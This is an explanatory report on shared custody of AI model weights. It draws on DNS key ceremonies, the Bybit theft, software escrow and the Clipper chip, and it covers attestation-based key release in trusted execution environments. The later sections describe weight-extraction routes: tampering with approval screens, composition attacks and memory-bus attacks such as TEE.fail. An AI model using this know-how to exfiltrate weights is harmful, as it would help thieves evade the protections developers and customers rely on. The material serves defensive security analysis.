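The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers detect forged answers by checking digital signatures, which all depend on one key, the root key signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key in hardware security modules (HSMs). Verisign maintains the root zone, the list at the top of the DNS, and signs it with shorter-lived keys, which IANA must sign with the root key.

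According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, there are usually four ceremonies a year, each approving Verisign's keys for three months. Each of the two sites has seven crypto officers drawn from the internet community outside IANA, and three of the seven must take part to activate an HSM. A separate group of seven people holds shares of a key for recovering the backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to use it.

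CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. Staff take the equipment out of safes. It includes a laptop that starts from a read-only DVD. The officers' smart cards are in individual safe deposit boxes.
2. The officers use their cards to activate the HSM.
3. The operator connects a USB drive with Verisign's request and starts the signing program.
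4. The program checks the request and displays the keys it is about to sign, with the dates on which the signatures begin and expire.
5. The HSM signs the keys.

The quorum makes the system reliable as well as secure. If each officer independently had a 90% chance of being available, fewer than three would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies. If all seven had to attend, more than half of ceremonies could not go ahead.

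Most of the effort goes into letting outsiders check what happened. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* lists an annotated script and audit camera footage for a 2026 ceremony with two sessions of two and a half hours each. The ceremonies seldom follow the script exactly. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, recalled that ceremony 57, in April 2025, was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script.

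Replacing the root key is slower still. According to a schedule from DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators, the new key appeared in January 2025 and will start signing on 11 October 2026, and the old key will be revoked in January 2027. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* described the process as smooth and predictable.

A developer, a host and a customer could copy most of this procedure for the master key that protects their weight keys. They couldn't hold a five-hour ceremony each time a server restarted, so they would need quicker approvals for daily use. They would also have to protect the result, because releasing a weight key produces another secret, whereas a DNS ceremony produces a public signature and leaves the root key in the HSM.

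### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the loss included 401,347 units of the currency ether. The money was in a cold wallet, an account that the company kept offline, and moving any of it required at least three approvals. Each signer had a separate key rather than a share of one key, and software on the blockchain counted the signatures.

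Bybit's staff believed they were making a routine transfer to an internet-connected wallet for everyday use. They prepared it with Safe{Wallet}, another company's web service for collecting approvals. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken control of a Safe developer's computer and planted code aimed at Bybit's signers. The code made the page show the expected transfer while the signers signed a transaction that replaced the software controlling the wallet.

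CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* explains that the attackers used hidden functions in the replacement to empty the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who was the last to sign, said afterwards that the transaction had been masked. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that somebody removed the malicious code from Safe's website two minutes after the theft. Investigators found the code in a copy that a browser had saved. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

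The signers could also have checked each transaction on the hardware device that stores a signer's key, which has its own display. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an analyst who said that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. This repeats the problem of the inattentive second person, except that the attackers had given every signer the same convincing reason not to look.

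The thieves never broke the cryptography or stole a signer's key, and the quorum worked as designed. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* classifies the attack as a supply chain compromise because the weak point was a supplier. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multiple signatures no longer guarantee security if an attacker can compromise the signers or manipulate what they see. It is right about manipulated displays, but extra signers still protect well against one dishonest signer or one stolen key.

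Signers who all rely on the same screen don't provide independent checks. A forgery good enough to fool one of them will probably fool the others, so adding a fourth or fifth signer would hardly help.

The DNS ceremony has a similar weakness, because the officers rely on one laptop to show them what the HSM is about to sign. IANA limits the risk with the read-only system disk, the script and the recordings. A thief would have to tamper with the software before the ceremony, and the evidence would be public afterwards.

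For model weights, the most likely mistake is to let the cloud host supply everyone's approval page. The developer and the customer would each have their own key, but the host could still choose what they approved. The page might show a request to load copy 3 on a server in the weight enclave, while the message they signed released the key to a different machine. Each organisation should therefore run its own approval software, preferably from different suppliers, and check the file's hash and the receiving server's identity on a separate device. Requests should also be short enough to read, because people will approve without looking if the device shows a long string of digits they can't interpret.

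### After the parties approve

Even if the developer, the host and the customer do all of this properly, an administrator who can read the server's memory can copy the weights once the server has decrypted them.

Until that moment, the division protects the stored file very well. A thief who steals the disk and one party's share learns nothing about the weights, and neither does the host, which owns the disk. Each party can also refuse the next request. If the servers lose the weights whenever they restart, a developer that withdraws its approval can stop an honest host from running the model after the next restart, but it can't stop a host that has kept a decrypted copy.

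The parties could require approvals more often, but that would only limit how long the weights stay in memory. The machine's operator could still copy a terabyte from memory to a fast disk in a few minutes, unless the processor hides the weights from the operator.

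## Escrow: software deposits and the Clipper chip's two key holders

If a developer with a veto over a weight key goes out of business, its customer can lose the use of the model because nobody remains to approve the key's next release. Software buyers have a similar problem. A vendor usually keeps a program's source code, the version its programmers write and edit, and gives the customer a version that computers can run but programmers can't easily change. If the vendor fails, the customer can't repair the program. To guard against this, the vendor can deposit the source code with an escrow agent under an agreement between the vendor, the customer and the agent.

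### How a software deposit works

Contracts differ in detail, but most follow the same course:

1. The vendor makes the deposit. Under Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template*, for software that customers use over the internet, it has 20 business days to upload a complete copy and must send another after each new release.
2. The agent tests the deposit. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British agent NCC runs an integrity test, a full verification or both, depending on what the parties have agreed.
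3. The customer reports a release event, typically that the vendor is insolvent or has seriously failed to maintain the software.
4. The agent notifies the vendor, which can object by sending "contrary instructions", a written statement that the event hasn't happened or that the vendor has put it right. The dispute then goes through whatever process the contract provides.
5. If the vendor agrees, or stays silent until the notice period ends, the agent releases the deposit.

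The last two steps come from *What you need to know about the software escrow release process*, by Escode, an escrow agent. It explains the rule about silence as a way to deal with vendors that simply shut down.

Some tests of a deposit prove much more than others. An integrity test generally shows that the files are readable and complete. In a full verification, engineers build the program from the deposited code and check that it runs. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), advises public bodies to have someone verify that the deposit is complete, correct and working. *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, by Overly and Karlyn, suggests that the vendor pay for the test if the deposit fails it.

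Receiving the code doesn't by itself entitle the customer to use it. The contract has to license use after release and set limits, for example by allowing the customer to repair the program for its own purposes but not to sell it.

### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

Insolvency is an awkward release condition, because bankruptcy law can undo the contract that contains it. In the US, the trustee in charge of a bankrupt company's affairs may "reject" contracts that both sides still have to perform. Licensors used to escape unprofitable licences this way. In 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code to stop a rejection from unilaterally cutting off a licensee's right to use the licensed property, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

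Suppose a government agency pays $4 million a year for a licence to run release R7, the invented model, on its own machine. The developer goes bankrupt in the third year and the trustee rejects the licence. Under the U.S. Bankruptcy Code's *Section 365(n)* (2008), the agency may treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights to R7. If it keeps them, it must continue paying, and it can't make the trustee correct faults. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* explains that the licensee keeps its rights only as they stood immediately before the case began, so the agency gains no right to R8 if the developer finishes that model later.

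The section also leaves two gaps that a contract has to fill. According to *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009), by the law firm Cooley, the section doesn't oblige the licensor to deliver anything unless the licence or a supplementary agreement says so. An escrow agreement can create that duty. The licence must also exist before the bankruptcy starts, and a promise to grant one in the event of bankruptcy is probably unenforceable.

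A government customer needs a licence to the weights from the first day, even if it can't read them until the escrow agent releases the key. A customer that only sends questions to the developer's servers may have no licence to the weights for section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code to preserve. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so it probably covers secret weights, although it's unsettled whether copyright protects them.

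### How often escrow is used, and why deposits disappoint

Escode's *Please release my software escrow* ranked lack of support as the leading cause of release in 2018, followed by bankruptcy and joint instruction by the parties. Bankruptcy had come first at the end of the dot-com boom. Lack of support often follows a merger, when the new owner discontinues a product. The ranking gives no rates, so a buyer can't use it to estimate what share of deposits customers ever claim, or how many of those they manage to use.

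The ways escrow can fail are better known. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow*, drawing on an article by the lawyer Heather Meeker, lists poor documentation, missing build instructions and customers who lack the skill to use the code. Deposits also fall out of date. Escrow companies sell verification, so they have a reason to make untested deposits sound risky. Still, the list is believable, because on release the customer has to read and rebuild the code without the people who wrote it.

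### One more copy to steal

Escrow protects the customer against losing the software, but it does not keep the software secret, and it adds a copy at an organisation that neither the vendor nor the customer controls. This is a serious drawback for model weights, because nobody can recall them once they leak.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four sites hold readable weights and each has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft over three years is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. Adding a readable deposit at a fifth site raises it to 14.0%.

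The developer can avoid most of that increase by encrypting the deposit under its own weight key and giving the key to a separate holder, or splitting it between two. A thief then has to steal from both places. If the thefts are independent and each has a 3% chance over three years, the chance of both is about 0.09%. They may not be independent, since the same spies could target both organisations. But even if a thief who had the file also got the key one time in ten, the deposit would raise the total chance of theft by only about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for an unencrypted deposit.

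If the customer already has an encrypted copy of the weights on its own machine, the escrow agent can hold only the key, which is far easier to guard than a terabyte in regular use.

However, an agent can't test a file it can't read. For each new version, the developer, the agent and the customer could meet once, use the key from the agent's own HSM to decrypt the file and load the model on an isolated machine, and put test questions to it. If the answers match those of the live service, they record the file's hash and erase the machine. They use the agent's copy of the key because the test would otherwise show only that the developer's copy works.

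### The Clipper chip

The US government ran a supervised procedure of this kind in the 1990s, to deposit keys only. In 1992, AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, and AT&T agreed to build it into the device. In return, the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

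The White House made its case for the Clipper chip in *Public Encryption Management* (1993). Encryption protected businesses and private citizens, but it could also hide terrorists and drug dealers. Clipper would give the public stronger encryption than the existing standard and still let investigators with legal authority listen. Investigators would gain no new powers to tap telephones, and nobody had to buy the chip. Clipper's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the existing standard, so an attacker would have about 17 million times as many keys to try.

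NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* followed in February 1994. It used "escrow" in the dictionary sense of something a third person holds until a condition is met, in this case that an official had shown legal authority for the wiretap. NIST reported that seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals had complained that the government proposed the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system.

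Each Clipper chip had a permanent unit key. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a temporary session key, and each chip transmitted a 128-bit law enforcement access field before the conversation. The field contained the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits) that let the other chip detect alterations. The chip encrypted the whole field under a family key common to all the chips. An investigator with the family key could read the serial number, but needed that chip's unit key to recover the session key and listen to the call.

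### Two agencies, two halves

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two key holders. A random pad would split every unit key into two components, one for each agency.

*Key Escrowing Today* describes how Clipper chips got their keys. Dorothy Denning, an outside reviewer of the system, wrote it with Miles Smid, who managed the programme.

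1. Before each session, the two agencies separately generated random numbers and sealed them on floppy disks in tamper-detecting packages.
2. Officers from both agencies met in a secure room, opened a double-locked safe together and loaded the disks into a workstation. They also typed arbitrary characters to add randomness.
3. The workstation computed a unit key for each chip and split it into two components. It encrypted the components with another key, made from numbers that both agencies had supplied.
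4. A machine wrote the unit keys onto the chips, at about 120 an hour.
5. The officers erased the key data from the workstation and carried the disks home. Each agency kept four copies of its components in double-locked safes at two sites.

If an officer had to leave the room, everyone left, and both agencies had to be present to reopen it. A thief who emptied all of one agency's safes still couldn't decrypt even that agency's components, because the other agency held half of the numbers needed. The weak point was the workstation, which held every unit key from the session in readable form. The standard had required each agent to generate its own component independently, but in this procedure one machine generated both.

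Releasing the key components was just as elaborate. Investigators had to send both agencies a request that identified the people involved, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration, and the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypting machine. A government attorney had to confirm the legal authority. Two officers from each agency then carried their disks to the listening post, checked the machine's serial number against the request, loaded the components and typed in the date the authority expired. The machine combined the components internally and displayed no keys. When the wiretap ended, the investigators had to erase the unit key and send both agencies confirmation. If none came, the agencies would alert the Department of Justice.

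By June 1994 the agencies hadn't released any operational keys. The planners intended to automate the procedure so that investigators could decrypt a call within two hours of a valid request.

Clipper is in some respects a better model for weights than commercial escrow, because investigators received a key to one machine for a limited time, whereas a software customer receives the source code permanently. Its choice of key holders was much weaker. The White House had promised two independent entities, but both agencies belonged to the same executive branch as the federal investigators, and one of them employed the programme's manager. Splitting the keys between them protected the public against a corrupt official in either agency, but much less against an administration that decided to misuse the keys.

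### Blaze's attack

Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. After he and a colleague published a factual summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with a chip closely related to Clipper. It agreed to let him publish whatever he found.

Blaze wanted to know what stopped a user from encrypting with the chip while withholding the field that investigators needed. A chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it had received a valid field. The card rejected a field if he inverted any single bit or reused a field from an earlier session key. But the checksum had only 16 bits, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could program a computer to try random fields on his own card until the card accepted one, then send that field with his messages. The recipient's chip would accept it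 too, but investigators would find a meaningless serial number and no usable session key.

Denning and Smid put the average search at 42 minutes, or about 26 attempts a second. They argued that such a search was useless for live telephone calls, that AT&T's telephone device gave users no way to test fields, and that production cards could lock after too many failures. An AT&T spokesman made a similar distinction in an account published by EFF, a digital rights group. NIST replied in June 1994 that the basic design objective had clearly been met. These answers were fair for telephones but weaker for e-mail, where a sender can wait 42 minutes, and Blaze's finding had made the card lock necessary.

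Blaze's trick made the two key halves useless against any user who knew it, even though both halves stayed secret and neither agency was breached. A deposit of weights could fail in the same way. A developer that regretted its agreement could deposit a weakened model, or a key that didn't decrypt the weights. Every later hash check would match because the hash came from the bad file, so someone would have to run the model to discover the problem.

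The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. According to the Crypto Museum, the AT&T device was the only product that used Clipper, and the chip was defunct by 1996. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end but didn't cause it. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target, and a programmed chip cost $26 when software could encrypt for almost nothing. As for the government's fears, he noted in 2011 that the latest official wiretap report recorded encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and that it hadn't kept investigators from the evidence in any of them. He suggested that they could usually get the unencrypted data, or the keys, from somebody's computer.

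### The 1997 critique of key recovery

After Clipper, the government proposed wider schemes in which private companies might hold the keys, and used export controls to encourage adoption. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) that any such system creates a new path to the data and new collections of keys worth stealing.

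They didn't think splitting keys removed the problem. It would at least double the agents' costs, and attackers would have two new targets: the system that assembled the parts and the whole key it produced. Insiders might abuse their access for money, out of ideology or under blackmail, and a rogue company or government might make the abuse official policy. Agents would also have to keep keys for years, during which one might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor of its customers.

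Some of their objections were specific to secret wiretaps. Investigators wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge. The deadline left little time to check a suspicious request, and the secrecy removed the owner's vigilance, which the paper called the first line of defence. The paper covered only technical risks and costs, so it couldn't settle whether catching more criminals would justify them. It showed that the government's promise to satisfy everyone depended on systems that nobody knew how to build at that scale.

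Model weights are easier to escrow than encryption keys. There would be a handful of deposits instead of millions of keys, the developer would know about every request, and the agent could take days to check one. Abelson and colleagues accepted that owners of stored data sometimes have good reason to want a recoverable key. But their warnings about valuable targets and the later fate of the agents apply in full, and a frontier model is probably worth more to a thief than most of the keys they had in mind.

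### Escrow services for AI models

At least one company, Codekeeper, already sells escrow for AI. Its page *What is AI escrow* lists weights, version histories and training data among the items a deposit can cover. The service is a three-party agreement with daily updates. Another page, *AI escrow*, gives the example of Builder.ai, which was once valued at $1.5 billion and entered insolvency in 2025. After Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026, Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* argued that escrow is no longer optional once a company's operations depend on AI. These are sales pages, so they show what Codekeeper offers but not how well the service works.

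Codekeeper explains that on release, the customer's engineers rebuild the system from the deposit "on the same model or another". For a customer of a closed model, using another model is the realistic option. The customer can deposit its own prompts, settings and workflows, but only the developer could deposit the weights.

Daily automatic updates suit prompts, which change often and take up little space, but they would be a bad idea for frontier weights. A developer releases a new version only a few times a year, and a permanent connection from its storage to an outside company would give thieves another way in. If the developer also deposited credentials, an option Codekeeper offers, anyone who stole the deposit could get into other systems too.

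Codekeeper's other form of recovery, which is more useful here, is to keep paying for hosting for an agreed period so that the system stays up while the customer arranges a replacement. If a frontier developer became insolvent, an agent could similarly pay the cloud host and take over the developer's share of the approvals, without anyone having to make another copy of the weights.

### What a usable deposit must contain

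If the customer does have to run the model itself, it needs more than the weights. It also needs the model's architecture, the software that runs it and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes. Without the standard instructions and filters that the developer normally uses with the model, the customer will get answers that differ from those it tested and approved. It also needs a precise list of the chips, memory and drivers on which someone last ran the deposit successfully. A thief can spend months working out missing pieces, but an agency that has just lost its supplier may need the system the same week.

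The deposit should leave out the training data and training code, which aren't needed to run the model and would also give a thief some of the developer's know-how. The drawback is that a customer agency without the developer's data and staff could make only limited changes to the weights, whereas a competent programmer can correct a fault in source code. Old deposits also accumulate, so whenever the parties test a new version, they should destroy the weight key of the previous one.

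### Who could act as agent

Commercial escrow companies have the contracts and experience handling disputes, but few would be equipped to resist the intelligence services that might want a frontier model. Government facilities have better vaults, but a federal agency isn't neutral if the government is the customer, and splitting custody between two federal agencies would repeat Clipper's mistake. A rival developer has the skills, but also an obvious reason to examine the weights.

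Different organisations can hold the encrypted file and its key because the two have different requirements. The file needs ample, reliable storage and could stay in the customer's own building. The key needs a small HSM and a holder who will refuse an improper request, even from a government. Two private holders under separate management, each with half of the key, would be better than one. Their contracts should specify who takes over if either goes bankrupt or changes owners, and both the developer and the customer should have to approve the successor.

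A court or a national security order might compel both holders at once, even if they are privately owned, particularly if they are in the same country. Putting one half abroad would make that harder, but it would also slow a legitimate release and expose that half to another state's demands.

### When the agent should release the key

A government customer and a developer would want different rules for the same events:

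| Event | What the customer would want | What the developer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Developer files for bankruptcy | Immediate release | Release only if the service stops and no buyer takes it over |
| Developer ends support for the model | Release on the last day of support | No release if it offers a newer model |
| Developer doesn't answer the agent | Release after a few days | No release without proof that the company has closed |
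| National emergency | Release on an official's signature | Release only after an independent decision |

Disputes over whether a developer may withdraw a model because it objects to the customer's use are harder, and an escrow agent shouldn't have to settle them by interpreting a vague release clause.

For weights, the developer is right that silence shouldn't trigger release. If it did, someone could get the key by forging the customer's request and blocking the developer's e-mail throughout the notice period. The agent should require positive evidence, such as a court filing, and should telephone named people at both organisations using numbers it recorded at the start. If source code is wrongly released, a court can order the customer to stop using it and pay damages, but it can't retrieve weights that have gone to a third country.

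The customer has a stronger case on end of support, since a newer model may not pass the tests the customer's work requires. The customer can tolerate a slow release if the agent keeps the hosted service running in the meantime, or if the agency has tested a second supplier.

The contract should also adopt Clipper's limits on the use of a released key. The key should go to one named machine for a fixed term, with a duty to confirm erasure afterwards. Clipper's officers identified the machine by checking its serial number against the request, but a forger could have copied that number. They also relied on the investigators to erase the key. A holder of weights would want much stronger evidence about the machine before releasing the key.

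## Releasing the key only to a verified machine

Many current processors can supply stronger evidence than a serial number by signing a report that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. This process, called attestation, lets a key holder release a weight key only to a machine that runs an agreed program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the machine's operator can't read the memory. If the hardware works as its makers intend, a government customer can run the model on its own computer in its own building without being able to copy the weights.

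### How a TEE hides memory from the operator

A large server usually runs several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor starts them and divides the memory between them. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's hosted service, the infrastructure provider can normally read anything in the host's memory. Cohere is concerned about its customers' prompts, but the weights are in the same kind of memory.

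In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts memory with a key that stays inside the chip and blocks the hypervisor from the decrypted contents, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

Most of a frontier model's arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the GPU needs a protected mode too. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host's access to its memory, and the software in the virtual machine encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts the weights and computes on them in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues point out that in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the server's main processor. If that TEE fails, the GPU's protection fails too.

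For attestation, the chip computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software as the virtual machine starts. It puts the measurement, its firmware versions and its security settings into a report, then signs the report with an attestation key that is supposed to stay secret inside the chip. All the later steps depend on that secrecy.

### NVIDIA's reference design

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference design for running closed models on customers' machines. Developers now protect their models by keeping them behind their own cloud services, but many customers want to process their data in places they control. NVIDIA offers the design as a way to satisfy both groups.

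Suppose the government agency in the invented ledger wants to run release R7 in its own building. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* would have the parties proceed like this:

1. The developer builds and signs the software image for the virtual machine, encrypts the weights and writes a release policy. It loads the weight key and the policy into a key store on the agency's premises.
2. The agency's administrators configure the firmware, the hypervisor and the GPUs' confidential mode, and start the developer's image.
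3. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPUs, tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the values that the policy allows.
5. The key broker, which is part of the key store, confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. It then sends the weight key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
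6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

If the agency recorded a good set of evidence on Monday, loaded altered software on Tuesday and sent Monday's evidence again, the verifier would reject it because Tuesday's nonce is different. The verifier also rejects evidence that shows unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong state.

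NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to withhold the key if anything fails to match, and to log each release without recording the weights, the keys or anyone's prompts. The log could feed the custody ledger directly, since it shows when each copy's key was released and to what software.

Withholding the key after any mismatch is the safe choice, but it will cause outages. If the agency installs a firmware update on Tuesday night and the developer hasn't yet approved the new version, R7 won't start on Wednesday morning. The parties therefore have to plan updates together. They also have to resist preventing outages by approving a long list of versions in advance, since some may later turn out to be insecure.

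### Who runs the key store and the verifier

NVIDIA says the model provider controls the encrypted model and its keys. But the design puts the weight key in a key store in the customer's building, so the claim is true only if the customer can't administer that store.

Agency staff with the administrator account could get the weights without attacking the processor. They could add the measurement of their own image to the policy and have that image copy the weights to disk, or replace the verifier with a program that approves everything. Some key stores would let them export the key. Attestation gives reliable evidence to whoever runs the verifier, so it doesn't protect the developer if the agency runs it.

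| Who administers the key store and verifier | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Works on an isolated network | Customer can release the key to any machine |
| Developer, from its own site | Developer can refuse any request | Needs a connection, and the developer can cut the customer off |
| Outside company | Neither party can change the policy alone | One more organisation to trust |
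| Developer and customer together, using an HSM in the customer's building | Works on an isolated network, and policy changes need both | Customer has physical possession of the HSM |

Fortanix, a security company, sells a key store with an HSM that customers can install on their premises or rent as an online service. Fortanix's management software checks the attestation. The company advertises that no administrator, cloud operator or privileged insider can access the weights. That is true only if the key store's administrators can't access them either, and a correct measurement of the model's virtual machine doesn't show whether they can.

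The developer can't release the key from its own server if the model runs on an isolated network. At Los Alamos, for example, o3 ran on a classified network, where a virtual machine would be very unlikely to reach a key broker in San Francisco. The best arrangement for such a network is probably the one in the last row of the table, with any change to the policy requiring a quorum from both organisations. The verifier has to run inside the HSM or in a TEE whose measurement the HSM checks, because otherwise an administrator could tamper with the verifier without touching the HSM.

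Isolation also delays the effect of revoking a certificate. When a manufacturer learns that an attestation key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, but an isolated verifier will keep accepting the key until someone carries in the new revocation list. If the agency imports the list once a month, a stolen key could keep working for up to a month after revocation.

Where a connection is possible, the parties could use threshold decryption to avoid relying on a single verifier. The developer and the agency would each run a verifier, check the same evidence separately and send a partial result only if satisfied. The virtual machine would combine the results inside protected memory. A corrupt verifier on one side could not release the key alone, but forged evidence signed with a stolen attestation key would pass both checks.

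### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and carries the conditions for unlocking them. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains that the builder and the custodian both sign the policy, which lists the approved software measurements and the platform evidence that the broker must receive. The custodian operates the key-release service.

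The standard also deals with an attack that a nonce doesn't stop. The agency could run an approved virtual machine beside an unprotected one, pass the broker's nonce from the unprotected machine to the approved one, and send the approved machine's genuine evidence back to the broker. To prevent this, the approved virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The broker encrypts the weight key to that public key. The unprotected machine can forward the evidence, but it can't decrypt the weight key it receives, because the private key is inside the approved virtual machine.

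The standard also requires the virtual machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals, a requirement not mentioned in NVIDIA's steps. If the machine fails to renew, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. With daily renewal, a developer that withdrew its permission would expect the model to stop within a day. This depends on the approved software working correctly and on a clock that the operator can't turn back. Siddique concedes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't by itself prove that memory has been erased.

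Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The company released the standard as a developer preview, with a software kit and 91 test cases. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU, so they verify the logic but not the hardware.

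In Siddique's own trial, the broker released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. He calls the 91 passes a self-test, not independent certification, and the specification hasn't reached version 1.0. A developer could use the specification now to write down release conditions in a form both sides can inspect, but shouldn't yet rely on the software to guard frontier weights.

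The joint signature is the most useful part for shared custody, because it prevents the custodian from quietly changing the agreed conditions. It works only if the broker enforces the signed manifest. The broker holds the weight key, so a custodian that can modify the broker can ignore the manifest. If the custodian is also the customer, the joint signature doesn't settle who should administer the key store.

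### Leaks through approved software

Attestation shows which program is running, not that the program is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved serving application with a function for exporting the weights, which would still be there after a perfect attestation. Such functions are common because engineers save copies of a model while they adjust it, and diagnostic tools write memory to disk after a crash. Somebody has to read the code and remove these functions before the developer approves the image.

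Reviewers also need to check how functions can be combined. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data, and they say that current AI chips have no mechanism against this. For example, one operation might legitimately copy a block of weights to a shared buffer, and another might send the buffer's contents to the user as output. Their suggested remedies include fusing operations into larger units that a reviewer has checked as a whole, so that an attacker can't rearrange the pieces.

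The link between processor and GPU also leaks a little information. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, found that the driver encrypts the contents of messages to the GPU's management processor but not the data describing the message queue. The analysts could find the relevant table by searching memory for an entry that held its own address. This exposes the pattern of traffic but not the weights. They considered the technology a major step forward but complained that its proprietary components make it hard for outsiders to analyse.

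### The effect on speed

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-native performance" on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends this to a whole rack. It gives no percentage, so a buyer should measure the slowdown on its own model.

The slowdown should be small for large models, because the extra work comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between chips, while the GPU does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers at normal speed. Loading the weights is the heaviest transfer. If encryption cut the speed of the link from 50 gigabytes a second to 10 (invented figures), loading a terabyte would take 100 seconds instead of 20, once per restart. A 1,000-token question is about 4 kilobytes and would cross the link almost instantly at either speed. Small models that answer short questions spend a larger share of their time on transfers,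 so they should slow down more. Models spread over many GPUs also exchange intermediate results constantly, which is why the protection of links inside a rack matters.

Even a modest loss of speed would cost money. An operator that needs 100 servers without protection would need 106 if each lost 5% of its speed, and 112 if each lost 10%. The extra servers would be cheap compared with training a replacement for stolen weights, provided that the protection works.

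### Attacks on the memory bus

Researchers have published several ways to break the TEEs in servers. Three sets of attacks published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 all require someone to open the machine. Another attack, published in May 2026, needs only software.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment, under 45 minutes |
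| Battering RAM, 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and a cheap device |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Software only |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory. The memory sits on boards separate from the processor, and all data passing between them travels over wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data on the bus, so tapping the wires should reveal nothing useful.

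The encryption's weakness is that it is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current TEEs encrypt data using the key and the memory address, so the same data written to the same address always give the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt a block but can see when it repeats.

In a simplified example, a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and writes each bit to the same address. The eavesdropper records the ciphertexts C7, 1E, 1E, C7. If C7 stands for 0, the key begins 0110, and if it stands for 1, the key begins 1001. Only two candidates remain for the whole key, however long it is, and the eavesdropper can try both. Real programs don't store secrets this simply, so researchers have to find places where repeated ciphertexts reveal something about the key, as they did in TEE.fail.

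Repetitions in ciphertext can also leak model weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by analyzing these repetitions.

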